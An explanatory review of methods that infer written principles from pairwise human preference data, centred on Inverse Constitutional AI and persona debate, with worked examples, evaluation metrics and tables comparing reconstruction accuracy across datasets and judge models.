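# Multi-agent debate and single-pass summarisation for extracting principles from human preferences

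## From recorded choices to written principles

A pairwise preference records which of two responses to the same prompt a person, called the annotator, judged better. Developers collect thousands of these records because much of the training and ranking of language models depends on them. Each record holds the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice, but not the reason for it. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to recover the reasons by having a language model read the choices and write short rules, called principles, that would explain them. Most of these methods ask the model for an explanation once per comparison. A proposal from June 2026 has several model personas argue about the comparison first, but it is not obvious that this produces better principles.

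### What a preference leaves out

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can be frozen. The first response says yes in three paragraphs and confidently gives storage times in a numbered list. The second says yes in two sentences, as long as the rice cools quickly, and expresses uncertainty about how long it keeps. The annotator picks the first. They may have found the storage times useful or the list easy to read, taken the length as a sign of effort, or disliked the admission of doubt. They may also have been tired after dozens of comparisons that afternoon. The dataset records the same choice whatever the reason.

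Developers use such marks mainly to train and evaluate models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model, which assigns a score to any response, to the annotators' choices, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. For evaluation, Chatbot Arena, a public service where visitors compare the answers of different models, turns their votes into a ranking. Two research datasets, AlpacaEval and PRISM, often come up alongside it. AlpacaEval has 648 comparisons, each with labels from four annotators. PRISM has 8,011 conversations in which 1,396 people from varied backgrounds compared models on value-laden and controversial topics.

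Training on the rice comparison pushes a model a little towards everything the first response had and the second lacked. That is fine if annotators mostly wanted the storage times, but if they were mostly impressed by length, the model learns to pad. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that annotators sometimes favour assertiveness or correct grammar over truth. It looks for such habits in about 13,000 existing comparisons, using GPT-4o-mini to decide which response each candidate rule favoured. The rule "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to about 97% of the comparisons from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and where it applied it matched the annotator's choice 57.1% and 57.7% of the time respectively, compared with 50% by chance. On AlpacaEval, a rule in favour of numbered lists matched 73.4% of the choices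 where it applied, but it applied to only 12.2% of the comparisons. A rule that puts neutrality ahead of information did better than chance on PRISM (58.0%) and worse on Chatbot Arena (40.8%), so models trained on the two datasets would presumably differ in temperament, and their developers might not know why.

The missing reasons also make a model hard to steer. A developer who suspects that a reward model likes padding would have to look for that preference among millions of parameters. Findeis and colleagues suggest two ways to correct it with a written list of principles. The developer can delete the line about length and have a model relabel the data under the edited list, or remove the comparisons that support the unwanted rule. They also give an example from PRISM, whose researchers had noticed that annotators born in one region ranked a model called Mistral-7b unusually high but offered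 no concrete explanation. Principles inferred from 30 of that group's choices suggested that they preferred concise answers. With so few comparisons and no held-out test, this is only a hypothesis, but it gives a developer a specific preference to act on, which the ranking did not.

### Constitutional AI and its inverse

Written principles were first used in this kind of training to produce preferences, rather than being extracted from them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) argues that RLHF needs tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to feasibly understand or summarise. The team, at Anthropic, replaced the human labels for harmfulness with about ten plain-language principles, which they called a constitution. In the first stage of training, a model answered a harmful request, then repeatedly criticised its answer using a randomly drawn principle and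 rewrote it. The team fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produced pairs of answers, and a model picked the better of each pair according to a principle. These machine-made preferences, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, trained the preference model that supplied the reward. The team says it chose the principles in "a fairly ad hoc and iterative way".

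*Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Anthropic began moving away from a constitution that listed standalone principles, towards one that teaches the model why it should act in certain ways. Anthropic now holds that a model needs these reasons to handle situations that no rule covers. Methods that infer principles from data still mostly produce lists of standalone principles.

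Constitutional AI starts with principles and ends with preferences. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) starts with the preferences and looks for the principles. Findeis and colleagues write the task as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \left\{\ \mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\ \ \text{s.t.}\ \ |c| \le n\ \right\}$$

Here $c$ is a candidate constitution and $|c|$ is the number of principles in it. The original preferences are $p_o$. The term $p_M(c)$ stands for the choices that a language model $M$ makes over the same comparisons when its prompt contains the constitution, and agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two sets of choices are identical. So, among all lists of at most $n$ principles, the task is to find the one that leads the model to repeat as many of the annotators' choices as possible. If a dataset has 200 comparisons and the model, with the list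 in its prompt, picks the annotator's response in 130 of them, agreement is 65%. (An MIT thesis by Timothy Kostolansky, from May 2024, uses the same name for a related problem; Findeis and colleagues note that it leaves out this test of agreement.)

The cap $n$ prevents the list from containing one narrow rule for every comparison, which could reach near-perfect agreement while explaining nothing. The capped constitution is a lossy compression of the choices, and some of them will not fit any short list.

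The formula also includes the model $M$. A list that works well with one model may work badly with another, because the model has to decide which principles apply and what to do when two conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that, for this reason, a flat list of principles is not yet a decision rule.

The formula does not include the annotator's reasons, so a constitution scores highly if it leads to the same choices, even if no annotator had its principles in mind.

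### What "single-pass" describes

Searching every possible list of principles is infeasible, so ICAI generates candidates from individual comparisons. For each comparison, it shows a model the annotator's choice and asks for principles that would explain it. Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic ICAI*, call these explanations "single-pass" and object that they miss much of the nuance in complex decisions. They propose using a persona debate instead.

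The label "single-pass" fits the stage in which a model explains the recorded choices, but it is misleading for ICAI as a whole. At that stage, no second model criticises the explanation, and the first model does not revise it. But by default ICAI uses two differently worded prompts and asks for several principles with each, so a single pass can still produce several reasons. The algorithm then clusters near-duplicates, tests the remaining principles against the recorded choices, and discards those that do not help reproduce them, so a poor explanation from the first stage can be removed later.

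Later testing cannot add a principle that no explanation contained, though. If every pass over the rice comparison produces "select the more detailed response", but the annotator cared about storage times, clustering and filtering cannot recover that reason. If debate improves the result, it would most naturally do so by improving the pool of candidate principles.

### Two procedures called debate

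The word "debate" has two meanings in research on language models, which people confuse. In the older sense, debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for a person to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two agents see the same question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides who won. The proposal relies on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

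Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who knew nothing about passports can now rank the two options. Under ideal play, the debate follows a single line of argument, and an agent that switches to a new one (Hawaii, say) loses. The judge therefore does not hear everything relevant to the decision, such as the beaches or the weather in February.

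Much of the continuing work on this game concerns the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one, and so tests whether rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while groups of model judges made no significant gain under any protocol for combining judges.

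Debate in the newer sense has no judge. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses it to get better answers from existing models. Several instances of a model answer a question independently. Each then reads the others' answers and writes a new one, repeating this step for a set number of rounds. Most of the experiments used three instances of the ChatGPT of the time and two rounds. Accuracy rose from 67.0% for a single instance to 81.8% on arithmetic expressions with six two-digit numbers, and from 77.0% to 85.0% on grade-school word problems. The instances almost always ended in agreement, sometimes on a correct answer that none of them had given at the start.

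Persona debate over preferences belongs with this second procedure. Kingslin and colleagues use it to gather several competing rationales for a choice that an annotator has already made. The judges mentioned in their abstract are the models and decision trees that use the finished principles to predict preferences. Results on the 2018 game have little bearing on persona debate, because an ideal player in that game sticks to one decisive line of argument, while someone extracting principles wants the full range of considerations.

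The 2023 results are closer, but they do not transfer automatically either. An arithmetic problem has a correct answer, so researchers can check whether the revisions moved towards it, and agreement among the instances is welcome when the shared answer is right. Researchers have no known correct answer for checking a proposed reason behind a preference. A preference may also have several reasons, and a debate that ends in agreement could have dropped some of them.

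### One choice, many reasons

A fair test of debate would hold everything else fixed, including the preferences, the cap on the number of principles, the underlying model, and the later clustering, testing and filtering. In one arm, a model would explain each choice once. In the other, several personas would explain it, read one another's explanations and respond. The question is whether debate improves the constitution's fidelity, meaning its closeness to the considerations that actually led to the choices, by enough to justify the extra model calls. Researchers cannot observe fidelity directly in ordinary preference data, so they mostly measure how well the constitution predicts choices left out of the extraction.

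The rice example illustrates the argument for debate. At least four reasons fit the annotator's choice, and a model that explains the choice once may give only the most obvious one. A persona with a food-safety background might bring up the storage times, and an editor persona might bring up the list. Kingslin and colleagues argue more generally that many evaluations rest on several interacting criteria, while a label shows only the final choice.

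The result is very hard to check because all four reasons predict the mark that the annotator made, so the mark cannot show which persona was right. More data is of limited help, because "Select the longer response" and "select the more informative response" will often favour the same text. Only comparisons in which the shorter text is more informative can distinguish the two rules.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that quite different constitutions can fit a dataset equally well, and they do not claim that any annotator used a principle just because it fits. In three of six runs on AlpacaEval, their method produced a principle favouring verbose or redundant responses, which the annotators were probably not following consciously. They also caution that the apparent taste for assertive answers may only have been a reaction against models that hedge too much. Clifford and colleagues report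 that different methods of discovering principles can yield constitutions that predict the choices equally well but differ substantially in content. A constitution produced by debate may seem richer than one produced in a single pass, but if the two predict equally well, we cannot tell from the preference data whether the extra content came from the annotators or from the personas.

One solution is to collect people's reasons as well as their choices, as *Beyond Preferences* (2026) does. This provides better evidence, but it is still imperfect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. They may also respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which the paper treats as logically equivalent. Some recorded choices may have no stable reason behind them,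 but personas asked to debate such a choice would very likely still come up with several reasons.

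## How single-pass extraction works

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) turns recorded choices into principles in five steps, and a model explains individual comparisons only in the first step. Findeis and colleagues modelled it on older rule-learning algorithms, which propose many candidate rules and count how many cases each one fits. But ICAI's rules are ordinary sentences, so a language model has to determine how each one applies to a pair of texts.

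### One comparison through the five steps

To test the method on data with known principles, Findeis and colleagues built a set of 30 comparisons from three arbitrary rules, one of which was "prefer cats over dogs". One comparison is between two responses to a request for a funny short story about a human and their pet. The label favours Text A, in which Tom plays hide and seek with his cat, Mr. Whiskers, who knocks a stack of plates off the refrigerator. In Text B, a dog called Baxter drags his owner through the park after a squirrel and ends up in a puddle.

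In the generation step, a model receives both texts from this comparison, marked "selected" and "other", and proposes candidate principles that would explain the choice. Each must be a rule of at most ten words beginning "Select the response that". ICAI uses a neutral prompt and a second prompt that presents the annotator as looking for bad responses and requires rules that name a bad trait. It uses two because early trials with a single prompt did not produce varied enough rules. For the pet stories, plausible candidates are "features a cat as the pet", "involves a humorous pet-owner interaction" and "shows a pet breaking things". The first two appear in constitutions that ICAI produced from this dataset, while the third is made up for this example.

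Clustering sorts the candidates from all 30 comparisons into groups of near-synonyms. An embedding model converts each candidate into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then uses these numbers to divide the candidates into a chosen number of groups. Nine other comparisons pair a cat story with a dog story, so the cat rule should end up in the same group as rules like "features a cat instead of a dog". Subsampling then picks one rule from each group at random and discards the others.

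To test the surviving principles, a model reads the two texts in each original comparison without the label, along with a batch of the principles. For each principle it answers A, B, or "None" if the principle does not apply. The cat rule should favour the chosen text in all ten pet comparisons and get "None" in the other twenty. The breakage rule probably applies to one or two. The humour rule is harder to apply because both stories are funny and the prompt doesn't allow ties, so those ten answers may be little better than random.

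Filtering removes principles that do not help reproduce the labels and, by default, any that apply to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect answers and keeps the top *n*, usually five. The cat rule, with ten right and none wrong, goes into the constitution. The breakage rule is removed because it applies to too few comparisons. The humour rule might get six right and four wrong, which is enough if there is a place left. It was included in the constitution with the median score.

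A model then uses the finished list, included in its prompt, to judge comparisons, and chooses at random when no principle applies. The prompt gives no rule for weighing conflicting principles, which is part of what Clifford and colleagues object to.

On this dataset, a constitution with one principle reproduced 52.2% of the labels, one with three reproduced 75.0%, one with five 86.7% and one with ten 90.0%. Three principles should be enough to cover three rules, but ICAI often produced several principles for the same rule. The best five-principle list had two principles about ice-cream flavour and two about the colour blue.

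The principles favouring blue are unexpected, because Findeis and colleagues give the colour rule as "prefer green over blue". Yet the list with two of these principles matched 29 of the 30 labels, which would be very unlikely if ten of the labels favoured green. Most likely, the colour labels favoured blue, contrary to the description. If so, the extraction revealed an error in the description of the data that the researchers had missed, which is roughly the method's purpose.

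### Rebuilding the choices

Findeis and colleagues scored each constitution by comparing a model's judgments with and without it. Besides the three arbitrary rules, they used a synthetic dataset in which truthful, helpful and polite answers win, and flipped versions of this dataset and AlpacaEval in which the worse answer wins. The table gives average agreement with the labels over six runs.

| Preferences | Judge | Comparisons tested | Without constitution | With constitution |
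|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, arbitrary rules | GPT-3.5-Turbo | same 30 | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Synthetic, ordinary rules | GPT-3.5-Turbo | same 30 | 100% | 92.2% |
| Synthetic, ordinary rules flipped | GPT-3.5-Turbo | same 30 | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 65 held out | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65 held out | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| AlpacaEval flipped | GPT-4o | 65 held out | 26.9% | 66.4% |
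| AlpacaEval flipped | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65 held out | 35.9% | 39.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, user A | GPT-4o | same 12 | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, user B | GPT-4o | same 9 | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| PRISM, group A | GPT-4o | same 30 | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| PRISM, group B | GPT-4o | same 80 | 57.1% | 61.5% |

The constitution helps most when the labels go against what the model would have chosen. When the annotators' preferences are close to the model's, it helps little and sometimes makes results worse. GPT-4o did about four points worse on ordinary AlpacaEval with a constitution than without. Findeis and colleagues suggest this was probably because it followed a few short rules where its own judgement was more nuanced.

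The gain on flipped AlpacaEval is large, and it held up in a repeat experiment with 324 comparisons for extraction and 324 for testing (33.8% to 61.5%). But flipped labels are an artificial target. Anyone who knew about the flip could get 72.3% by reversing GPT-4o's default answers, which is better than the result with the constitution. One of the two generation prompts also includes a statement that the annotator was looking for bad responses, which happens to be true of flipped data. The result shows that a constitution can move GPT-4o far from its defaults, but it is a poor guide to how much one would help on ordinary human preferences.

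GPT-3.5-Turbo barely improved with the same GPT-4o-written constitutions, so a low score can come from the judge model rather than the constitution. Two models from another developer improved more with the best flipped constitution: Claude 3 Opus rose from 24.2% to 58.9% and Claude 3 Haiku from 36.9% to 59.7%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-4o. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may follow unusual constitutions more reliably.

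The Chatbot Arena and PRISM figures come from the same choices that produced the constitutions, and the samples are tiny. User A's gain is about one extra comparison out of 12, and user B's is half a comparison out of nine. Swapping the constitutions is more informative. In PRISM, group A is the Mistral-7b group mentioned earlier, and group B had ranked another model, Llama-2-7b, unusually low. With group A's constitution, GPT-4o matched only 37.9% of group B's choices, well below its score with no constitution. Group A's lists favour conciseness, while group B's are more varied but often favour more detail, so the lists do seem to capture a difference between the two sets of choices.

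One held-out success on unflipped human labels comes from Findeis and colleagues, who extracted constitutions from 100 comparisons in each of the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. They tested these constitutions on 1,000 new comparisons from each half. With GPT-4o-mini in every role, the constitutions beat the default judge on both halves. Constitutions from one half did not transfer well to the other, presumably because a harmless answer to a dangerous request is often unhelpful.

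### Habits in 13,000 comparisons

The search for annotator habits described earlier used only the first four steps. GPT-4o-mini generated and tested 400 principles on 1,000 comparisons, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues selected by hand the principles that looked like biases and ran the large test on those.

Besides favouring length and numbered lists, annotators strongly disliked vagueness. The rule "is overly general and vague" matched only 26.8% of the choices it applied to on Chatbot Arena and 26.1% on PRISM, so annotators picked the other response about three times in four. Formal language did slightly better than chance on all three datasets, and a casual, friendly tone did worse. A rule favouring divisive political statements matched 52.2% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 39.2% on PRISM, but the Chatbot Arena figure comes from only about 90 comparisons,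 too few to conclude that visitors tolerate such statements.

Some of the wording should be read with caution. The rule in favour of "overly lengthy" responses beat chance, but "contains redundant information" did clearly worse (39.7% on Chatbot Arena and 35.1% on PRISM). Annotators may have liked fuller answers, and the disapproving "overly" may have come from the prompt for bad traits. The AlpacaEval constitutions raise the same doubt. Both the best and the median list began with a principle in favour of redundant information, but when GPT-4o-mini tested nearly the same rule on all 648 comparisons, it applied to about 47 of them and matched 44.7%. Either the rule fitted a small sample by luck or the two models apply "redundant" differently. Either way, it would be rash to conclude that AlpacaEval's annotators like repetition.

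### Where reasons get lost

The generation step processes one comparison at a time, so it can produce rules that fit that comparison but are useless elsewhere. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that this happened often when they ran ICAI. One candidate was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. This rule may reflect a good general principle, such as preferring answers that engage with what the user cares about, but no later step rewrites candidates, so ICAI can only keep the rule or discard it.

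The random pick within each cluster makes this worse. Suppose a cluster contains four sensible rules about engaging with the user's interests and the one about Sahawiq, the hot sauce. There is a one-in-five chance that the Sahawiq rule is picked to represent the cluster. It then fails the test because it applies to almost nothing, and the four good rules are discarded with it. Findeis and colleagues also warn that with too few clusters, good principles may never reach the test.

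The filter loses a different kind of reason, one that is correct but uncommon. On PRISM, the rule in favour of more formal language matched 61.9% of the choices where it applied, a better rate than the length rule's 57.7%. But it applied to only 5.4% of the comparisons, about 400 of them, so the default threshold of 10% would remove it. The ranking also favours breadth among the rules that get past the threshold. A principle's net score is

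$$\text{correct} - \text{incorrect} = N \cdot r \cdot (2a - 1)$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $r$ the share to which the principle applies and $a$ its accuracy on those. Per 1,000 PRISM comparisons, the length rule would score about 149 (96.9% relevance, 57.7% accuracy). The rule for numbered lists would score about 76 (17.7% and 71.6%), even though it is right far more often when it applies. With only five places, a constitution tends to fill up with broad, weak tendencies.

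A constitution without biased principles does not show that the annotators were unbiased. Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of gender or minority bias in their lists, but they attribute this to limited data and the method's focus on broad principles rather than to the annotators' fairness. The filter would discard a principle describing a bias that appears in 2% of comparisons. Findeis and colleagues suggest generating more candidate principles per comparison and looking beyond the top principles for rules that predict small subsets well.

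Henneking and Beger also point out that ICAI has no reliable way to extract a rule that depends on the request. For example, annotators may want long answers to coding questions and short ones elsewhere. A rule about length would then be right for one kind of question and wrong for the other, and these cases could cancel out in the count.

### Grouping comparisons before explaining them

One remedy for over-specific rules is to show the model several similar comparisons at once, as Kostolansky's thesis did. He embedded 5,000 comparisons from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, clustered them, and had GPT-4-turbo write principles for each cluster from ten examples. GPT-3.5-turbo then used these principles to predict 30 other choices in the same cluster. Average accuracy ranged from 51.7% to 68.3% depending on the settings.

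The clusters formed around the topic of the conversation instead of the reason for the choice. Kostolansky also had a model relabel 10,000 comparisons, half under a principle of helpfulness and half under one of harmlessness, to see whether clustering could separate the two. Nearly every cluster was an even mix, partly because both principles often favoured the same response, as the rival reasons did in the rice example. He suggested writing a principle for each comparison first and then clustering the principles, which is the order ICAI uses.

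Findeis and colleagues tried giving the model five random comparisons at a time. Agreement rose from 66.4% to 72.1% on flipped AlpacaEval but fell from 84.4% to 69.4% on the flipped synthetic set. They therefore kept single comparisons as the default, and suggest that a mix of both might give more varied principles.

Henneking and Beger made two revised versions of ICAI. The simpler version asks for more general principles and replaces the random pick with the candidate closest to the centre of its cluster. The more elaborate version goes back to grouping comparisons. It uses three embedding models to cluster the differences between chosen and rejected responses, separately for content, style and sentiment. It then takes sets of three comparisons from the tightest clusters and puts each set into one prompt. In the first version of the paper, *Unlocking Transparent Alignment Through Enhanced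 Inverse Constitutional AI for Principle Extraction* (2025), the prompt asks for rules that "explain two to three of the grouped choices". On synthetic data, at least two of the three comparisons in each of the top five sets came from the same underlying rule.

They tested the revisions on three datasets. The first was synthetic, with HH-RLHF responses that GPT-4o had rewritten to follow one of five known principles. The second contained pairs of UltraFeedback responses whose ratings differed by at least two points out of five. The third was ordinary harmlessness data from HH-RLHF. As a control, they gave the judge an irrelevant constitution about things like cats and dogs.

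| Dataset | Test comparisons | Irrelevant constitution | Original ICAI | General prompt, central pick | Grouped comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50 | 62.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| UltraFeedback, clear gaps | 500 | 47.0% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 500 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% |

The five-point gain on UltraFeedback is worthwhile, but the gains on synthetic data amount to about one comparison in 50, and neither revision made any real difference on the ordinary human data. Henneking and Beger do not name the model that ran the pipeline or report how much results varied between runs, so even the UltraFeedback gain needs to be replicated. On HH-RLHF, the original ICAI constitution beat the irrelevant one by only four points, which suggests that the data was the main difficulty. Henneking and Beger say the differences between responses in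 that dataset are so subtle that people struggle to guess the labels.

They also tried adding the UltraFeedback ratings to the generation prompt of the simpler revision, which took much less work. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.8%, slightly above the version with three embedding models. The ratings show how strongly someone preferred a response, which the choice alone doesn't, and here that information helped as much as the elaborate grouping. Most preference datasets have no such ratings, though.

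### What debate would have to improve on

ICAI is a stronger baseline for debate than a single prompt that asks a model to summarise a dataset. Debate would replace the step that generates candidate principles, but most of ICAI's strength comes from the later steps, which test the candidates against the labels and filter them. When Findeis and colleagues replaced testing and filtering with a random selection from the clusters, agreement fell from 86.7% to 51.7% on the arbitrary rules and from 66.4% to 40.8% on flipped AlpacaEval. Removing the variety from generation, by asking a single neutral prompt for one principle per comparison, mostly had a much smaller effect. Agreement fell by less than five points on three of the four datasets, but from 84.4% to 62.8% on the flipped synthetic set, where results also varied widely between runs. Better candidates can help, but checking them against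 the labels mattered more on these datasets.

Principles can be fluent and still barely help a model match annotators' choices. Findeis and colleagues included a baseline, adapted from a method called PopAlign, in which the model writes principles for each new comparison without seeing any annotator's choices. Many of these principles read like ICAI's. On flipped AlpacaEval, GPT-4o agreed with 30.2% of the labels when using them, close to its 26.9% with no principles and far below its 66.4% with ICAI. Personas that argue well but draw mainly on the model's own standards for a good answer would have the same problem.

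ICAI can also work from very little data. Using 65 flipped comparisons, it got GPT-4o to 66.4% on new ones, compared with 38.5% for a small reward model fine-tuned on the same data. Findeis and colleagues expect a reward model with plenty of data to outperform ICAI, but not to be readable. One AlpacaEval run cost about $2.20 in 2024, and generation takes two model calls per comparison. A debate in which three personas each speak twice would take at least six, so a fair test would have to let ICAI use the extra four calls for more prompts.

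## How fidelity and coverage are measured

Researchers usually score a constitution by how often a model applying it agrees with held-out human choices, so a better score may come from the model rather than from the constitution's principles.

### Discoverer, annotator and executor

Clifford and colleagues (June 2026) split the work into three roles. The discoverer reads labelled comparisons and proposes principles. The annotator model takes one principle and one comparison and votes A, B, or N/A if the principle does not apply. The paper calls this model the "annotator", which could be confused with the people who made the original choices. The executor uses the constitution or the votes to predict one choice per comparison.

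In ICAI, the discoverer generates and clusters candidate principles, the annotator model tests them, and the executor is the judge that reads the finished list. Persona debate changes only the discoverer.

An executor can be a simple voting rule instead of a language model. A majority vote picks the response that more principles favour. A priority vote follows the applicable principle that was most accurate on the training data and ignores the others. Anyone can check either rule's result by hand, but a model judge that answers "A" leaves no record of which principles it relied on.

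### The four measures

Suppose there are $N$ comparisons. Let $y_i$ be the response the person chose in comparison $i$, and let $v_i^P$ be the annotator model's vote under principle $P$. Then

$$\mathrm{coverage}(P)=\frac{\#\{i: v_i^P\neq \mathrm{N/A}\}}{N},\qquad \mathrm{accuracy}(P)=\frac{\#\{i: v_i^P=y_i\}}{\#\{i: v_i^P\neq \mathrm{N/A}\}}$$

These are the $r$ and $a$ in ICAI's ranking formula. A whole constitution covers a comparison if at least one of its principles applies to that comparison.

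The other two measures use the executor's predictions. If executor $E$ predicts $\hat y_i^{E}$ on each of $n$ held-out comparisons, its reconstruction accuracy and its agreement with another executor $E'$ are

$$\mathrm{RA}(E)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i^{E}=y_i\big],\qquad \mathrm{Agr}(E,E')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i^{E}=\hat y_i^{E'}\big]$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Agreement ignores the human choices, so two executors can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

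A small example shows how the measures can diverge. A constitution has two principles, P1 and P2, and the executor takes a majority vote, or tosses a coin if there are no votes.

| Comparison | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7–8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | right | right | wrong | N/A | N/A | N/A |
| P2 | N/A | right | wrong | right | N/A | N/A |
| Vote with P1 and P2 | right | right | wrong | right | coin toss | coin toss |
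| P3 | N/A | N/A | N/A | N/A | right | wrong |
| Vote with P1, P2 and P3 | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |

P1 covers 60% of the comparisons with an accuracy of 5/6, and P2 covers 40% with an accuracy of 3/4. Together they cover 80%. The vote gets seven of the covered comparisons right and one wrong, and coin tosses on the other two get one right on average, so the expected reconstruction is 8 out of 10. Adding P3 raises coverage to 100%, but expected reconstruction stays at 8 out of 10 because P3 is right half the time, the same as a coin toss. In general, a principle that applies to $k$ previously uncovered comparisons with accuracy $a$ adds $k(a-\tfrac12)$ correct predictions on average.

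A new principle that overlaps with the old ones can also do harm. On Chatbot Arena, Clifford and colleagues found that majority votes became less accurate once a list grew beyond 20 to 30 principles, because weak principles could outvote better ones. A debate that produces a longer list will probably raise coverage, but higher coverage alone is weak evidence that the list is better.

If P2 had been right on comparison 6, it would have conflicted with P1 there. A priority vote would follow P2, whose accuracy would be 100%, and its expected score would be 9 out of 10. A majority vote would tie, and breaking the tie with a coin toss would give an expected score of 8.5. (Clifford and colleagues break ties in favour of response A instead.) A model judge would settle the conflict on grounds not given in the list.

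Principle accuracy is also unreliable when coverage is very low. When DeepSeek v3.1 Chat ran ICAI on AlpacaEval, the 30 selected principles had an average accuracy of 88.0% on the training comparisons and 59.4% on the test comparisons. The median principle applied to only about two of the 520 training comparisons (0.4%), so high accuracy was easy to reach. At least half of the principles applied to none of the 128 test comparisons.

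### One list, several sets of choices

Clifford and colleagues ran unrefined ICAI in 18 configurations, pairing each of three datasets (PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena) with each of six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat. For each configuration, they chose the 30 principles that together gave the best majority vote on the training data, then gave the same 30 to five executors. Two of the executors, a single decision tree and LightGBM, which combines many small trees, were learned from the votes.

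| Executor | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test agreement with model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 66.4% | 64.5% | – |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 73.4% |
| Priority vote | 65.2% | 60.1% | 71.0% |
| LightGBM | 68.8% | 61.3% | 72.8% |
| Decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 67.3% |

The majority vote did best on the training data, but its score fell by almost nine points on new comparisons, mostly because the selection had fitted the list of principles to the training labels. Scores on the comparisons used to produce a constitution are therefore a poor basis for comparing methods. The single tree did worst, perhaps because a small tree can use only a few principles for each decision. A tree would need more than 16,000 end points to reproduce a majority vote over 29 principles exactly.

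The model judge and the majority vote differ by less than four points in accuracy, yet they disagree in more than a quarter of cases. Since there are only two answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the averages imply that both were right on about 49% of comparisons, the judge alone on 15%, the vote alone on 11%, and neither on 24%. The constitution therefore leaves many of the decisions to the executor.

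It is tempting to credit the judge's higher score to a more intelligent use of the principles. Clifford and colleagues give a less flattering explanation: a judge can smooth over vague wording, add criteria that the list lacks and fall back on its own preferences. The DeepSeek constitution fits this explanation. Most of its principles applied to almost nothing, and the judge still reconstructed 68.0% of the test choices, compared with 61.7% for the majority vote. GPT-4o had matched 72.6% of AlpacaEval's labels with no constitution at all in the original ICAI experiments, so 68.0% is not evidence that the list helped. A comparison between debate and single-pass extraction should include the judge's score without any principles, and preferably a majority vote as well. If debate helps only when a model judge reads the list, the extra principles may be too vague to decide anything by themselves.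 (Revised principles bring the two executors closer together, though they still disagree on many cases.)

Results also depend on which model applies the principles. Clifford and colleagues took ten unrefined principles from each of the six models and had every model apply all sixty. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they voted for the same response about 73% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 73.0%, while its detailed results give 72.2% for unrefined principles and 73.0% for revised ones). When the same model applied the same principles again, it agreed with its earlier votes 80.5% of the time. So about eight of the 27 points of disagreement come from models interpreting a principle differently, and the rest appears even within one model. The prompt may contribute to this, since it tells the model to be decisive and to answer "None" only if a rule truly cannot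 apply, which turns near-ties into arbitrary votes.

Agreement was highest between GPT-4o and DeepSeek (79.9%) and lowest between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-nano (65.4%). Two of the six models date from 2024 and several are small, so stronger models may be more consistent. Still, a study that ran debate with one model and single-pass extraction with another would confound the effect of the procedure with that of the model.

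### How much of a difference is chance

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ comparisons, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.65$ and $n = 500$, the 95% margin of error is 4.2 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 69%. Many published tests use smaller samples.

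| Test comparisons | Margin at 65% accuracy | Where a test of this size occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | ±11.6 points | AlpacaEval in the original ICAI experiments |
| 128 | ±8.3 points | AlpacaEval in Clifford and colleagues |
| 400 | ±4.7 points | PRISM and Chatbot Arena in Clifford and colleagues |
| 500 | ±4.2 points | Henneking and Beger's tests on human data |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | HH-RLHF in the original ICAI experiments |

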